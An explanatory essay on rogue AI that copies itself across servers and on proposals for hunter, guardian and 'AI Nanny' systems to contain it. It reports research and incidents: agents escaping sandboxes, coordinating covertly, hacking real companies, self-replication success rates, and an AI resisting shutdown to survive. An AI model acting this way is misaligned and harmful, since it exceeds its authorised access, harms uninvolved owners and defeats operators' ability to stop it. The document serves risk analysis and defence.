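# Deploying AI to hunt and contain rogue AI systems

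## What a rogue AI is and how it could spread

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The worry mostly concerns AI agents, which take many actions on their own to pursue a goal. In an agent, a language model generates a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the result to generate the next command. If an agent escaped and began copying itself from machine to machine, its developer might be unable to switch it off. One proposed response is to use another AI system, called a hunter AI, to find the copies, cut them off from the network and delete them. How well this would work depends on what a copy consists of and what keeps it running.

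A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Running a model takes compute, which is processing hardware and time on it. Capable models usually need one or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. An agent also needs a harness, an ordinary program that turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back to the model. Autonomous replication means that an agent copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help.

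Loss of control is a broader idea. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The definition depends on what the operator can still do, regardless of the system's aims. An agent that deletes files against instructions is misbehaving, but if someone can stop it and restore the files, control remains. The paper proposes a warning scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have failed, corrections have no effect and few options for containment remain. Replication could push an incident towards the top of that scale, because the operator cannot reach copies on unknown machines.

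### Who can still switch it off

The simplest incident takes place on the developer's own servers. According to Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026), OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises between May and July 2026. Many were supposed to work alone, but the agents found that they could leave files and messages for one another in the company's store of software packages. They also found unintended routes to the wider internet. The difficulty for OpenAI was noticing this activity, because it owned the machines and could stop the processes, read the records and close the channel.

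The same OpenAI agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In such a break-in, the victim can lock the agent out of its own machines but cannot stop the model. The developer can halt the agent everywhere with one shutdown, as long as the weights have stayed with the developer, but it has no authority over the victim's machines. After the shutdown, the victim still has to deal with stolen passwords, altered accounts and any ordinary programs that run without the model.

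Copies of a rogue AI on machines nobody has mapped have no centre. Each copy holds its own weights and runs on hardware whose owner may not know it is there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe the result as a scattered population with no single off switch. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made the same point in October 2026, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Proposals for a hunter AI address this situation, which is still hypothetical. Anthropic stressed that fully autonomous self-replicating AI does not yet exist, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*.

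People could also release such a population on purpose, as criminals already do with other malicious software. The copies would be just as hard to remove, but police could look for the person who released them.

### What a copy needs to survive

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench to test skills in four areas that a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the model's weights, setting the model up on new compute, and persisting there for long periods. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the components, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The tests date from 2025, and they scored each skill separately, so they did not measure whether an agent would complete the whole sequence.

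For an open-weight model, getting the weights is the easy part of spreading. The agent can copy the file from the machine it runs on or download it from a public site. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights from a company that guards them. Weight files are also large. A mid-sized open model in the experiments of Air and colleagues takes up about 119 gigabytes. An escaped agent could install a smaller open model instead, but the system that spread would then be less capable than the one that escaped.

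The hardware has to be powerful enough to run the model. That mid-sized model needs two high-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while a smaller one runs on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Ordinary household devices are much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an Anthropic experiment that linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, to run one model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds.

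Somebody also has to pay for a rogue AI's computing time, knowingly or not. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) listed paid online work, cybercrime and taking over other people's machines as options. He thought a single reward for reporting a software flaw could cover several months of compute. Stealing access may be even simpler, because many owners leave their servers exposed to the internet. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a count by the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys of 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models. About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text.

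Finally, a copy must escape notice. Air and colleagues list the signs that would reveal one: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-serving processes and network scanning. But companies that work with AI produce the same signs every day, and the agents in the experiments did not always move or configure the files in the same way. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas enterprises take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure from the security firm Mandiant cited in the paper. This comparison probably makes the agent seem somewhat harder to catch than it is, because the 10 days covers intrusions in general, few of which involve moving 119 gigabytes.

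Hardware is currently the tightest of these limits. Air and colleagues judge that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough for current open-weight models to break into. Hardware was also a limit in Anthropic's experiments. Tom's Hardware reports that a very large open model, GLM-5.2, spread a much smaller model to all eight machines of a test network in four out of five trials, but GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and had to run on a separate server. The other open-weight models tested could not complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The test machines were emulated and had a port deliberately left open.

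While that holds, anyone hunting for copies can concentrate on GPU servers, which are a small fraction of the machines on the internet. But it may not hold for long. According to CBS News, Anthropic's researchers thought small models might be only months away from replicating unaided, though 24 Chasa adds that making a single copy might take days on these weaker devices.

### The self-replication study of May 2026

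The study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research is the most direct test of whether a model can complete the sequence. In the basic set-up, one machine held the agent and the weights, and a second machine on a closed network ran a flawed web application. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second machine, obtain login details and install a working copy of the model and its harness there. No human stepped in during a run. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a query. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in total, with different wordings and four common kinds of security flaw.

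The table gives their results against the first target. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models are closed, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 of 26 | 0 (0%) |
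| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 of 50 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 of 127 | 0 (0%) |
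| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals included, the largest Qwen model produced a working copy in about 7% of its runs. But refusals are a weak barrier, because the researchers found them inconsistent and anyone who has an open model's weights can train it not to refuse. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures its skill at breaking in and installing someone else's model, not at copying itself. Developers have since replaced several of these models with stronger ones.

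Breaking in was easier than copying. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs and left a working copy in 19%. The researchers attributed most of the late failures to timeouts during the transfer and to agents running out of working memory for text. Better harnesses could plausibly fix both problems. The success rate per attempt matters less than the supply of suitable targets, because an agent that fails can usually try again.

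Copies could make further copies. In one experiment, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next machine. The three jumps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

All the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and no intrusion detection or other defensive layer, and each stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt also named the target, and in the four-machine chain the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next. The study shows that a freely available model can carry out every step from break-in to working copy, but it doesn't estimate how many real machines could be compromised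 this way.

It also doesn't show whether an agent would attempt this without instructions. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, though the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. When models have tried to copy their own weights, researchers had usually set up a specific trigger, such as telling the model that it would be replaced.

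### What has changed since 2024

Two texts from autumn 2024 framed the argument about replication. Rohlf called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. A few weeks later, in November, the research organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, according to Air and colleagues, defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

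Rohlf argued that to spread by hacking, an AI would have to find and exploit flaws in real time, which no model could do in 2024. It would also have to attack remote systems that it could not inspect from the inside. He noted that computer worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, had become rarer because defenders issued patches faster and organised against outbreaks, and because the internet's software grew more varied. A worm that exploits one flaw cannot spread to machines that lack it. Rohlf also considered isolating agents a largely solved problem, provided that engineers used the right methods.

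The 2026 experiments have overturned his premise about hacking skill, at least against weak targets, and weakened the argument from worms. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that has no fixed list of flaws to exploit, so patching any one flaw would not have stopped it. An open-weight model small enough for a single GPU examines each machine and works out an attack for it. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines running various operating systems. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them (61.8% of the network). Machines without a GPU sent their queries to captured machines that had one, which partly gets round the hardware limit. The worm also exploited three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended, by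 reading the published security notices.

Rohlf wrote that letting an agent run arbitrary code is safe when the isolation is correct, though he named escape from a sandbox as the nearer concern. The July 2026 break-in began with agents escaping an environment that was supposed to hold them. That doesn't disprove his claim, but correct isolation has proved harder to achieve than he suggested.

Other parts of his analysis still stand. Capable models still need scarce hardware, and none of these experiments required an agent to earn the money for its own compute. Guan and colleagues had also planted common flaws throughout their network. Experimenters have demonstrated a version of the first ability in METR's definition, acquiring resources, by letting agents seize machines in the laboratory. The second, evading shutdown, remains largely untested. Guan and colleagues' worm could not hide and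 had built-in limits on its spread, and nobody tried to fight off the Palisade agents. How copies would behave under pursuit is therefore the least understood part of the problem and the most important one for a hunter.

Rohlf also suggested that, as a countermeasure, developers could build weaknesses or identifying marks into their models so that other systems could recognise them or limit what they do. He acknowledged that a hostile operator could remove the marks or never include them.

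### An agent that lives on other people's models

The closest documented case to a self-spreading rogue AI is a tool that people built and deployed. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system to record what attackers do. This one posed as an AI model left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a live model to carry them out.

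The agent searches for exposed AI models that belong to other people and uses them to plan its attacks, while the owners pay for the compute. Its instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, in a setting the operators called "Skynet" mode. The agent was to scan for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operators, and look for more exposed models and access keys. Symantec's researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, inferred that the designers meant the tool to sustain itself, with each break-in able to provide resources for the next.

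Symantec saw the tool's design but not how well it works, because the decoy recorded the instructions and never ran them. TechRadar notes that the company's report gives no number of victims, and according to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers had no evidence of the tool's use in real large-scale attacks. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses and were mostly general probing, so they are weak evidence of this one tool's reach.

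It does not seem to be the only one of its kind. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon's decoy servers caught agents searching for AI access keys between October and mid-November 2026. People had deployed those agents as well, and Amazon could not verify every result claimed in the captured records.

Symantec's agent is not a rogue AI in the sense used here, because human operators chose its goal, but its design still matters for how a hunter would have to work. An agent that uses someone else's model has no large file to move and needs no GPU of its own, so it would lack most of the signs that reveal a self-copying model. Deleting the model would destroy an innocent owner's property and leave the agent free to connect to another model. The remedies in this case are to put passwords on the exposed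 servers and cancel the stolen keys.

### The stages of a response

Security teams commonly divide their response to an intrusion into detection, attribution, containment, eradication and recovery. The early stages went quickly in a July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the institute was testing agents on hacking exercises with internet access switched on, and that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. On July 28 the institute detected unusual traffic passing through Tor, an anonymity network. Within about an hour its researchers had stopped the tests, isolated the machines and disabled access to the most capable models. They could act that quickly because they ran the tests themselves and knew which machines to isolate.

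Attribution means establishing which model is acting, where it runs and whether a person is directing it. These facts determine who can end the incident. If the weights are still on the developer's servers, calling the developer will do more than pursuing the model. Attribution is harder with an open-weight model, because a rogue copy on a rented server may look just like a copy run by a paying customer.

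Containment stops the agent from spreading. Responders isolate infected machines, block their traffic, cancel stolen passwords and repair the flaws that let the agent in. Eradication removes every working copy. Recovery, in which owners restore their systems and check that nothing remains, can take much longer than either.

A hunter AI would work on containment and eradication, and it would also have to do some of the detection, because it would be looking for copies that nobody had reported. It would be useful mainly against copies whose locations are unknown, and of little use against an agent on its developer's own servers or a break-in that the developer can end by stopping the model. Containing 95% of the copies would remove most of the danger for the time being, but eradication fails if even one survives, because that copy can start replicating again. In the Palisade experiments, a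 new copy took an hour or less. Even complete eradication would leave an open-weight model's file on public download sites, where another agent or person could use it. Anthropic's researchers, as quoted by CBS News, advise making systems harder for replicators to enter and also preparing for a world in which "they are here to stay".

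## Proposals for hunter and guardian AI

Proposals for using AI against rogue AI describe hunters, which start work after an escape, and guardians, which are already on watch when one happens. Nobody has tried either against a real rogue AI, and the published designs vary widely in how detailed they are. A NATO research group has drawn up something close to an engineering specification, though for a military purpose. The other authors mostly list what a defender would need or argue that work on one should begin.

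### Hunters released after an escape

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), publication PE-A4361-1 of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the fullest account of a hunter. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, can affect physical as well as digital systems, and can survive without human maintainers. He also assumes the authorities have concluded that it poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. The candidates are AI tools, a shutdown of the global internet, and nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. A hunting program would do less collateral damage than the shutdown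 or the explosions.

Vermeer's "hunter/killer AI" would spread from machine to machine as its target does, find the copies and remove them. He gives it three minimum requirements:

1. It has offensive hacking skills advanced enough to establish itself on new systems and run its own processes there.
2. It is capable enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing resources.
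3. It remains under human control or is effectively aligned with humans, which means that its goals match what people want.

He considers the first requirement practical to meet because the rogue AI would already have such skills. That inference is somewhat hasty, because the government that wants a hunter may have nothing comparable to adapt if the rogue AI came from a developer in another country or from one company well ahead of the rest. Palisade Research's replication experiments have since made the assumption more plausible, at least for easy targets.

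A hunter that nobody could recall would still meet the third requirement if its goals were good. Vermeer also suspects that the second and third requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep a hunter under control could make it too weak to win.

He classes the design as "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose builders have removed or restricted their agency. The label is odd for a hunter/killer AI, which has to break into unfamiliar machines, recognise an opponent that is trying to hide, and choose how to remove it. These tasks require considerable freedom of action.

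Vermeer does not describe how the hunter would recognise a rogue copy, what authority it would have on a machine whose owner had not agreed to it being there, or how it would stop once the copies were gone. Recognition matters most with an open-weight model, because a hunter that could not tell a rogue copy from a customer's would have to delete both or neither.

He suggests deploying the tools first, then restricting the internet to keep any surviving copies of the rogue AI from spreading or coordinating. This order makes sense because an early shutdown would strand a hunter that travels over the same network.

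### Digital vermin

Vermeer's second design, "digital vermin," targets the rogue AI's supply of computing power rather than its files. The idea came from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers. Vermeer adapts it as a weapon, comparing the world's computers to an ecosystem that a new species, the rogue AI, is rapidly taking over, and the vermin to a pest that people introduce on purpose to compete with it.

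The vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. Vermeer compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until a computer has no capacity left, and to cryptojacking, in which malicious software mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Like the hunter/killer AI, they would need advanced hacking skills. They would also have to modify themselves well enough to settle in new environments and compete with the rogue AI there. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so that people could halt or remove them after the crisis.

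Vermeer treats the switch as optional because, in such an emergency, stopping the rogue AI by any means might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and also because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it to turn the vermin off.

The second reason is a real problem, but it has a partial solution. The vermin could be designed to obey only shutdown orders that carry a valid digital signature, which an attacker cannot forge without the secret key. This protection would fail if the rogue AI stole the key or altered the code that checks the signature. Vermin that keep rewriting themselves might also lose the shutdown switch by accident, and only the copies without it would survive a shutdown order.

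Without an off switch, digital vermin would go on consuming the computing power of hospitals, banks and everyone else whose machines they had entered, and those owners would have to clear the infestation after the rogue AI was gone. But switching the vermin off too early would let the rogue AI use the processors again, because its weights would still be on the disks. Digital vermin can therefore only contain a rogue AI, and somebody would have to find and delete its copies while the vermin suppressed them.

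The vermin would be most useful on GPU servers, because a large model cannot run while another program fills the GPUs' memory. But a rogue AI with full control of a server could end the vermin's processes, and Vermeer acknowledges that a sufficiently capable one might wipe them out. The plan also depends on the AI not having already closed the security holes the vermin would enter through. He considers AI tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

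### Help that is smarter than humans

Vermeer asks what a government could do as a last resort. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, makes the broader argument for having defensive AI in his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023). He uses "rogue AI" more broadly than Vermeer does, to mean any powerful and dangerous AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the harm.

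Bengio argues that regulation may not be enough, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may skimp on safety when they compete, and terrorists or criminals may ignore the rules on purpose. He considers even a tiny remaining probability of a major catastrophe unacceptable, so he thinks humanity needs a "Plan B". He describes attacks, such as millions of computer viruses coordinating in ways that no human team could devise, that would overwhelm defences designed against human attackers. He concludes that it seems logical to counter an enemy smarter than humans with help that is also smarter than humans.

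His argument moves quickly from the premise of a smarter enemy to the conclusion that defenders need smarter help. But defenders own most of the machines, cables and power supplies, and can use them in some ways that do not require outsmarting the enemy. His examples also go well beyond escaped copies. They include AI "trolls" that study people online and persuade them to change their politics, and biological weapons developed with an AI's help. Deleting copies would not stop a pathogen already released, so a hunter could fill only part of the role he has in mind.

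Bengio does not propose releasing such a system now. He says researchers do not know how to guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a defensive AI could itself turn rogue if an operator took it over without authority or if its operators lost control of it. Even slight errors in its goals might lead it to protect its own existence. It would then resist shutdown and might copy itself across computers to survive, which is the behavior a hunter AI would be meant to stop.

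Bengio wants researchers to keep defensive methods confidential, because a rogue AI with internet access could read published methods and plan around them. He expects rogue AIs to rely on the latest published research, so unpublished advances could keep the defenders ahead. Secrecy would keep outside experts from checking a hunter AI for mistakes, but he wants laboratories in several democracies to do this work, and they could share results with one another.

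Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and was then at Meta, publicly disagreed with the warnings of catastrophe that the other two signed in 2023. He too expects AI to fight AI, but finds the prospect reassuring. He told *Time* magazine in February 2024 that smarter, good AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do.

LeCun's claim is a forecast about which side will be stronger. It doesn't cover who would run the good systems, how they would reach a copy on someone else's server, or what would make them stop. The comparison with the police also offers limited reassurance, because courts and governments can restrain or dismiss police officers, and no equivalent exists yet for a hunter AI. The strongest systems will not always be on the defending side either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

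### A defender that lives on the machine

The NATO design is much more specific about what the defender does. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that finds and defeats enemy malware on military computers. They belonged to a NATO research group that began work in 2016, before language models could act as agents, and the agent's enemy is malware rather than a rogue AI. But they assume that the malware adapts, hides and tries to destroy the agent, so the agent faces some of the same difficulties as a hunter of rogue AI.

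The group considers a single vehicle, ship or drone. It assumes that malware has compromised at least one of the onboard computers, or is suspected of having done so, and that the enemy may be jamming the radio. A person or an authorised process has installed the agent in advance. Each agent has a model of its surroundings, goals, possible actions, and rules of engagement that limit destructive actions.

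The agent works in a cycle. It collects data from the computer and the network and compares them with known patterns to detect problems. If it finds one, a planning component draws up possible responses. A second component picks one, removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds precautions. Before acting, the agent consults other agents or a command centre if it can do so safely. It then carries out the plan, checks whether each action worked and what effect it had, and adjusts the plan if necessary. It uses the outcome to improve later choices. If there is no time for planning, it may fall back on fixed rules that link a condition to an action.

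The agent has narrower authority than Vermeer's hunter. It may delete or quarantine software only on its host computer. It may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional, well-specified conditions, and only within a friendly network. Kott and colleagues use this limit to distinguish the agent from a "good virus", an idea that security experts had already rejected. They admit that the agent may break the computer it is defending, disable important software or destroy data. They think commanders must weigh that risk against the death and destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

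A group of agents can have a master that collects data and gives orders, or the agents can organise themselves as equals. A group of equals has no single point of failure, so isolated agents can keep defending their part of the system. Such a group is probably also harder to stop, because no one machine commands it.

Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, describe "artificial cyber hunters" that would patrol networks in secret, and note that such capabilities did not yet exist. Researchers have since built a prototype from open-source components. According to Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, it could take a defensive action when something else indicated an attack, which is well short of finding and outmanoeuvring a hidden opponent.

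### The argument for acting without people

Kott calls the agent's autonomy "a necessity, not luxury". Human experts are too scarce to guard the growing number of computerised systems, and a self-driving car or a drone has no expert on board. Sophisticated malware may cut or fake the link to a remote monitoring centre as one of its first actions. Some attacks also move too fast for humans to respond. If someone takes control of a car at high speed, the response has to come within seconds or less.

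Kott does not think that a human supervisor ready to take over the controls would solve the problem. He compares such a person to the passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger is out of practice and will probably do worse than the car. A human is even less likely to succeed in cyber-defence, where there is too much data and events move too fast for people to follow. He argues that people should influence the agent earlier, by choosing its goals, training data and tests, and afterwards by deliberately changing its goals and limits while it keeps running. He also wants a remote centre to work alongside the agent, with a clear procedure for each to hand over responsibility to the other.

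The argument is strong for a drone with a jammed radio, but only part of it applies to rogue AI. Most machines that can run a capable model today are in data centres, where staff can take a phone call and disconnect them. At the pace of the Palisade experiments, a self-replicating agent is also slower than the malware Kott has in mind, so people have time to act if they notice it. The shortage of experts is the part of the argument that applies best, because thousands of copies on thousands of networks would overwhelm the available responders long before any one copy became too fast for them.

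### Twenty-eight seconds in a cyber-defence agent's life

In an appendix to the report by Kott and colleagues, Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Alexander Kott describe an encounter between a defending agent and a hostile one to show how the design might behave. They stress that the times in the scenario are only illustrative. The defender is Blue-17, two friendly agents on neighbouring devices are Blue-19 and Blue-23, and the hostile agent is Red-35.

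| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 watches network traffic and scans the device's logs. |
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed. |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins its attack, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity. |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks its command node for instructions. |
| 3 | No answer has come, so Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23. |
| 5 | Both receive the message, but no reply reaches Blue-17. |
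| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting and selects a response by itself. |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or diverts Red-35's communications. |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature. |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software. |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 puts a fresh copy of itself on Blue-23's device. |

Blue-17 is not certain that it has identified Red-35 correctly, so it isolates the suspect in a decoy system and observes it there. Human control is weaker than the design suggests, because the command node has less than three seconds to answer before Blue-17 looks elsewhere. That is enough time for another computer to answer, but not for a person to read the message and think about it.

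In the scenario's most drastic act, Blue-17 replaces a fellow defender, Blue-23, because it treats the invalid signature as a sign that the enemy has taken over Blue-23. But an invalid signature only shows that the message is not genuine. Red-35 could have sent it in Blue-23's name and tricked Blue-17 into wiping a defender that was working properly. The replacement also conflicts with the main report's rule that an agent may destroy software only on its own computer. The scenario comes from a separate article, which may explain the conflict, but it still shows how easily writers can ignore a limit when the plot requires decisive action.

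De Lucia and his co-authors recognise that an agent able to copy itself might spread further than anyone intended. They suggest that several other machines should have to approve each move. They would also give the agent boundary rules, so that it removes or destroys itself if it finds itself outside its own network. Kott adds that in exceptional cases an agent may have to contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or self-destruct. De Lucia and his co-authors say that the methods for limiting the spread need more research. They also warn that Blue-17, because it can learn, might conclude after enough unanswered messages that asking its command node is pointless and stop doing so.

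The design works only on machines prepared in advance. The defender has to run outside the operating system it protects, because malware inside that system could otherwise disable it or feed it false information. Blue-17 can move to Blue-23's device only because somebody has already installed the necessary software there. If many organisations installed it, a rogue AI would have fewer places to run. But the defender could not follow it onto machines without the software, which is where unknown copies are most likely to be.

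### Standing guardians

Guardian AI takes preparation much further. An early sketch of the idea appears in a September 2007 talk, which the technology-ethics institute IEET has posted online. The speaker wanted to build on the networks that already identify and respond to computer viruses. Governments and security firms would add detectors and countermeasures for machine minds that threaten people.

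In his essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a far more powerful system, an "AI Nanny" that would delay the Singularity, the point at which AI would advance so fast that people could no longer predict or steer the result. The Nanny would be a powerful but limited general AI with the explicit goal of keeping the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he gives it mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. The delay could be permanent or last until people understood how to go through the Singularity safely.

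The Nanny would have to prevent many things besides a rogue AI. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* lists, among other features, a duty to block any technological development that would hinder the Nanny. It would also have to reinterpret its goals when people prompted it to, and hand over control to another AI at a time fixed in advance.

Those features conflict. Any technology that could force the Nanny to step down would also hinder it, so it would have a duty to prevent people from developing such technology. The handover would then depend on the Nanny following its instructions when the date came. Its successor would be another AI, so control would not necessarily return to people.

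AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection. According to GreaterWrong, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", one whose goals reliably serve humanity. If they are right, the Nanny would gain people little time, because they would have to finish most of the difficult work before switching it on. Goertzel acknowledges that the Nanny has its own risks but thinks it may be a necessary evil.

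*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, proposes a more modest task for guardian AI. It focuses on AI systems in everyday use, such as self-driving cars, which keep learning from experience and can drift from what their programmers intended. Separate oversight systems called "AI Guardians" would check whether an AI has strayed too far from its guidelines and, if so, bring it back into compliance.

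A guardian of this kind needs access to the system it oversees. A carmaker or an AI developer can provide that access, but the guardian would lose it if an agent escaped to a hijacked server. AI Guardians could therefore help prevent an escape or notice one early, but they would be of little use in hunting down the escaped copies.

### The designs side by side

The shutdown method is the least developed part of most of these proposals. The table leaves out LeCun's forecast because it is not a design.

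| Design | Trigger | Reach | Autonomy | Means of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter/killer AI | A catastrophic rogue AI that is spreading worldwide | Any machine it can break into | Restricted in principle, but the task calls for a lot | None specified beyond human control or good alignment |
| Digital vermin | The same emergency | Any machine they can break into | High, including changes to their own code | A kill switch, which is optional |
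| Bengio's defensive AIs | Attacks that human defenders cannot match | Probably several countries, with their governments' cooperation | Not specified | Not specified; research on keeping control comes first |
| NATO cyber-defence agent | Signs of malware on the machine it protects | Its own machine, and in exceptional cases others in a friendly network | High whenever it cannot reach people | Orders from a human controller if the link works; proposed self-destruction outside its network |
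| AI Nanny | None, because it is always active | Worldwide | Very high | Handover to another AI at a set time |
| AI Guardians | An AI system that strays from its guidelines | The systems they oversee | Enough to check and correct other systems | Depends on whoever operates them |

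## Whether the hunter must be more capable than its target

Bengio's case for defensive AI assumes that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves will need help that is also smarter than they are. The hunter may not need to be smarter than the AI it pursues, however, because "more capable" covers several separate advantages, and a hunter could lack some of them and still win.

| Part of capability | What it affects in a hunt | Who probably has the advantage |
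|---|---|---|
| Skill per copy | Whether one hunter can get into a machine and remove the copy there | Depends on which model escaped |
| Number of copies | How many machines each side can work on at once | The hunter if it starts early, the rogue AI if it spreads unnoticed |
| Speed | Whether removal keeps ahead of replication | Unclear, especially if people must approve the hunter's actions |
| Compute | How long and how widely each side can keep working | The hunter, if a government or large company backs it |
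| Knowledge of the target | How quickly the hunter finds and recognises copies | The hunter, if the developer of the escaped model helps |
| Lawful access | Whether the hunter has to break in at all | The hunter, wherever owners cooperate |

A hunter that is weaker than its target in one respect can make up for it in another. A hosting company can cut off a copy of a rogue AI by disconnecting the rented server it runs on, however good the copy is at hacking. The developer of an escaped model can run the same model in a laboratory, watch how it hides and look for the same signs elsewhere. That advantage shrinks if the hunter also runs on that model, because the rogue AI could then predict the hunter's methods about as well as the hunter could predict the rogue AI's. The defenders at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need superior skill, and worked with a weaker model than the intruders had.

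### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers have measured skill per copy better than any other part of capability. Open-weight models are probably the most likely to spread, because anyone can obtain their weights. A hunter would probably run on a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and the models best at hacking have consistently been closed. The gap in hacking skill between open-weight and closed models therefore gives a rough idea of the hunter's lead.

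In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and got as far on the network as a model almost seven months older.

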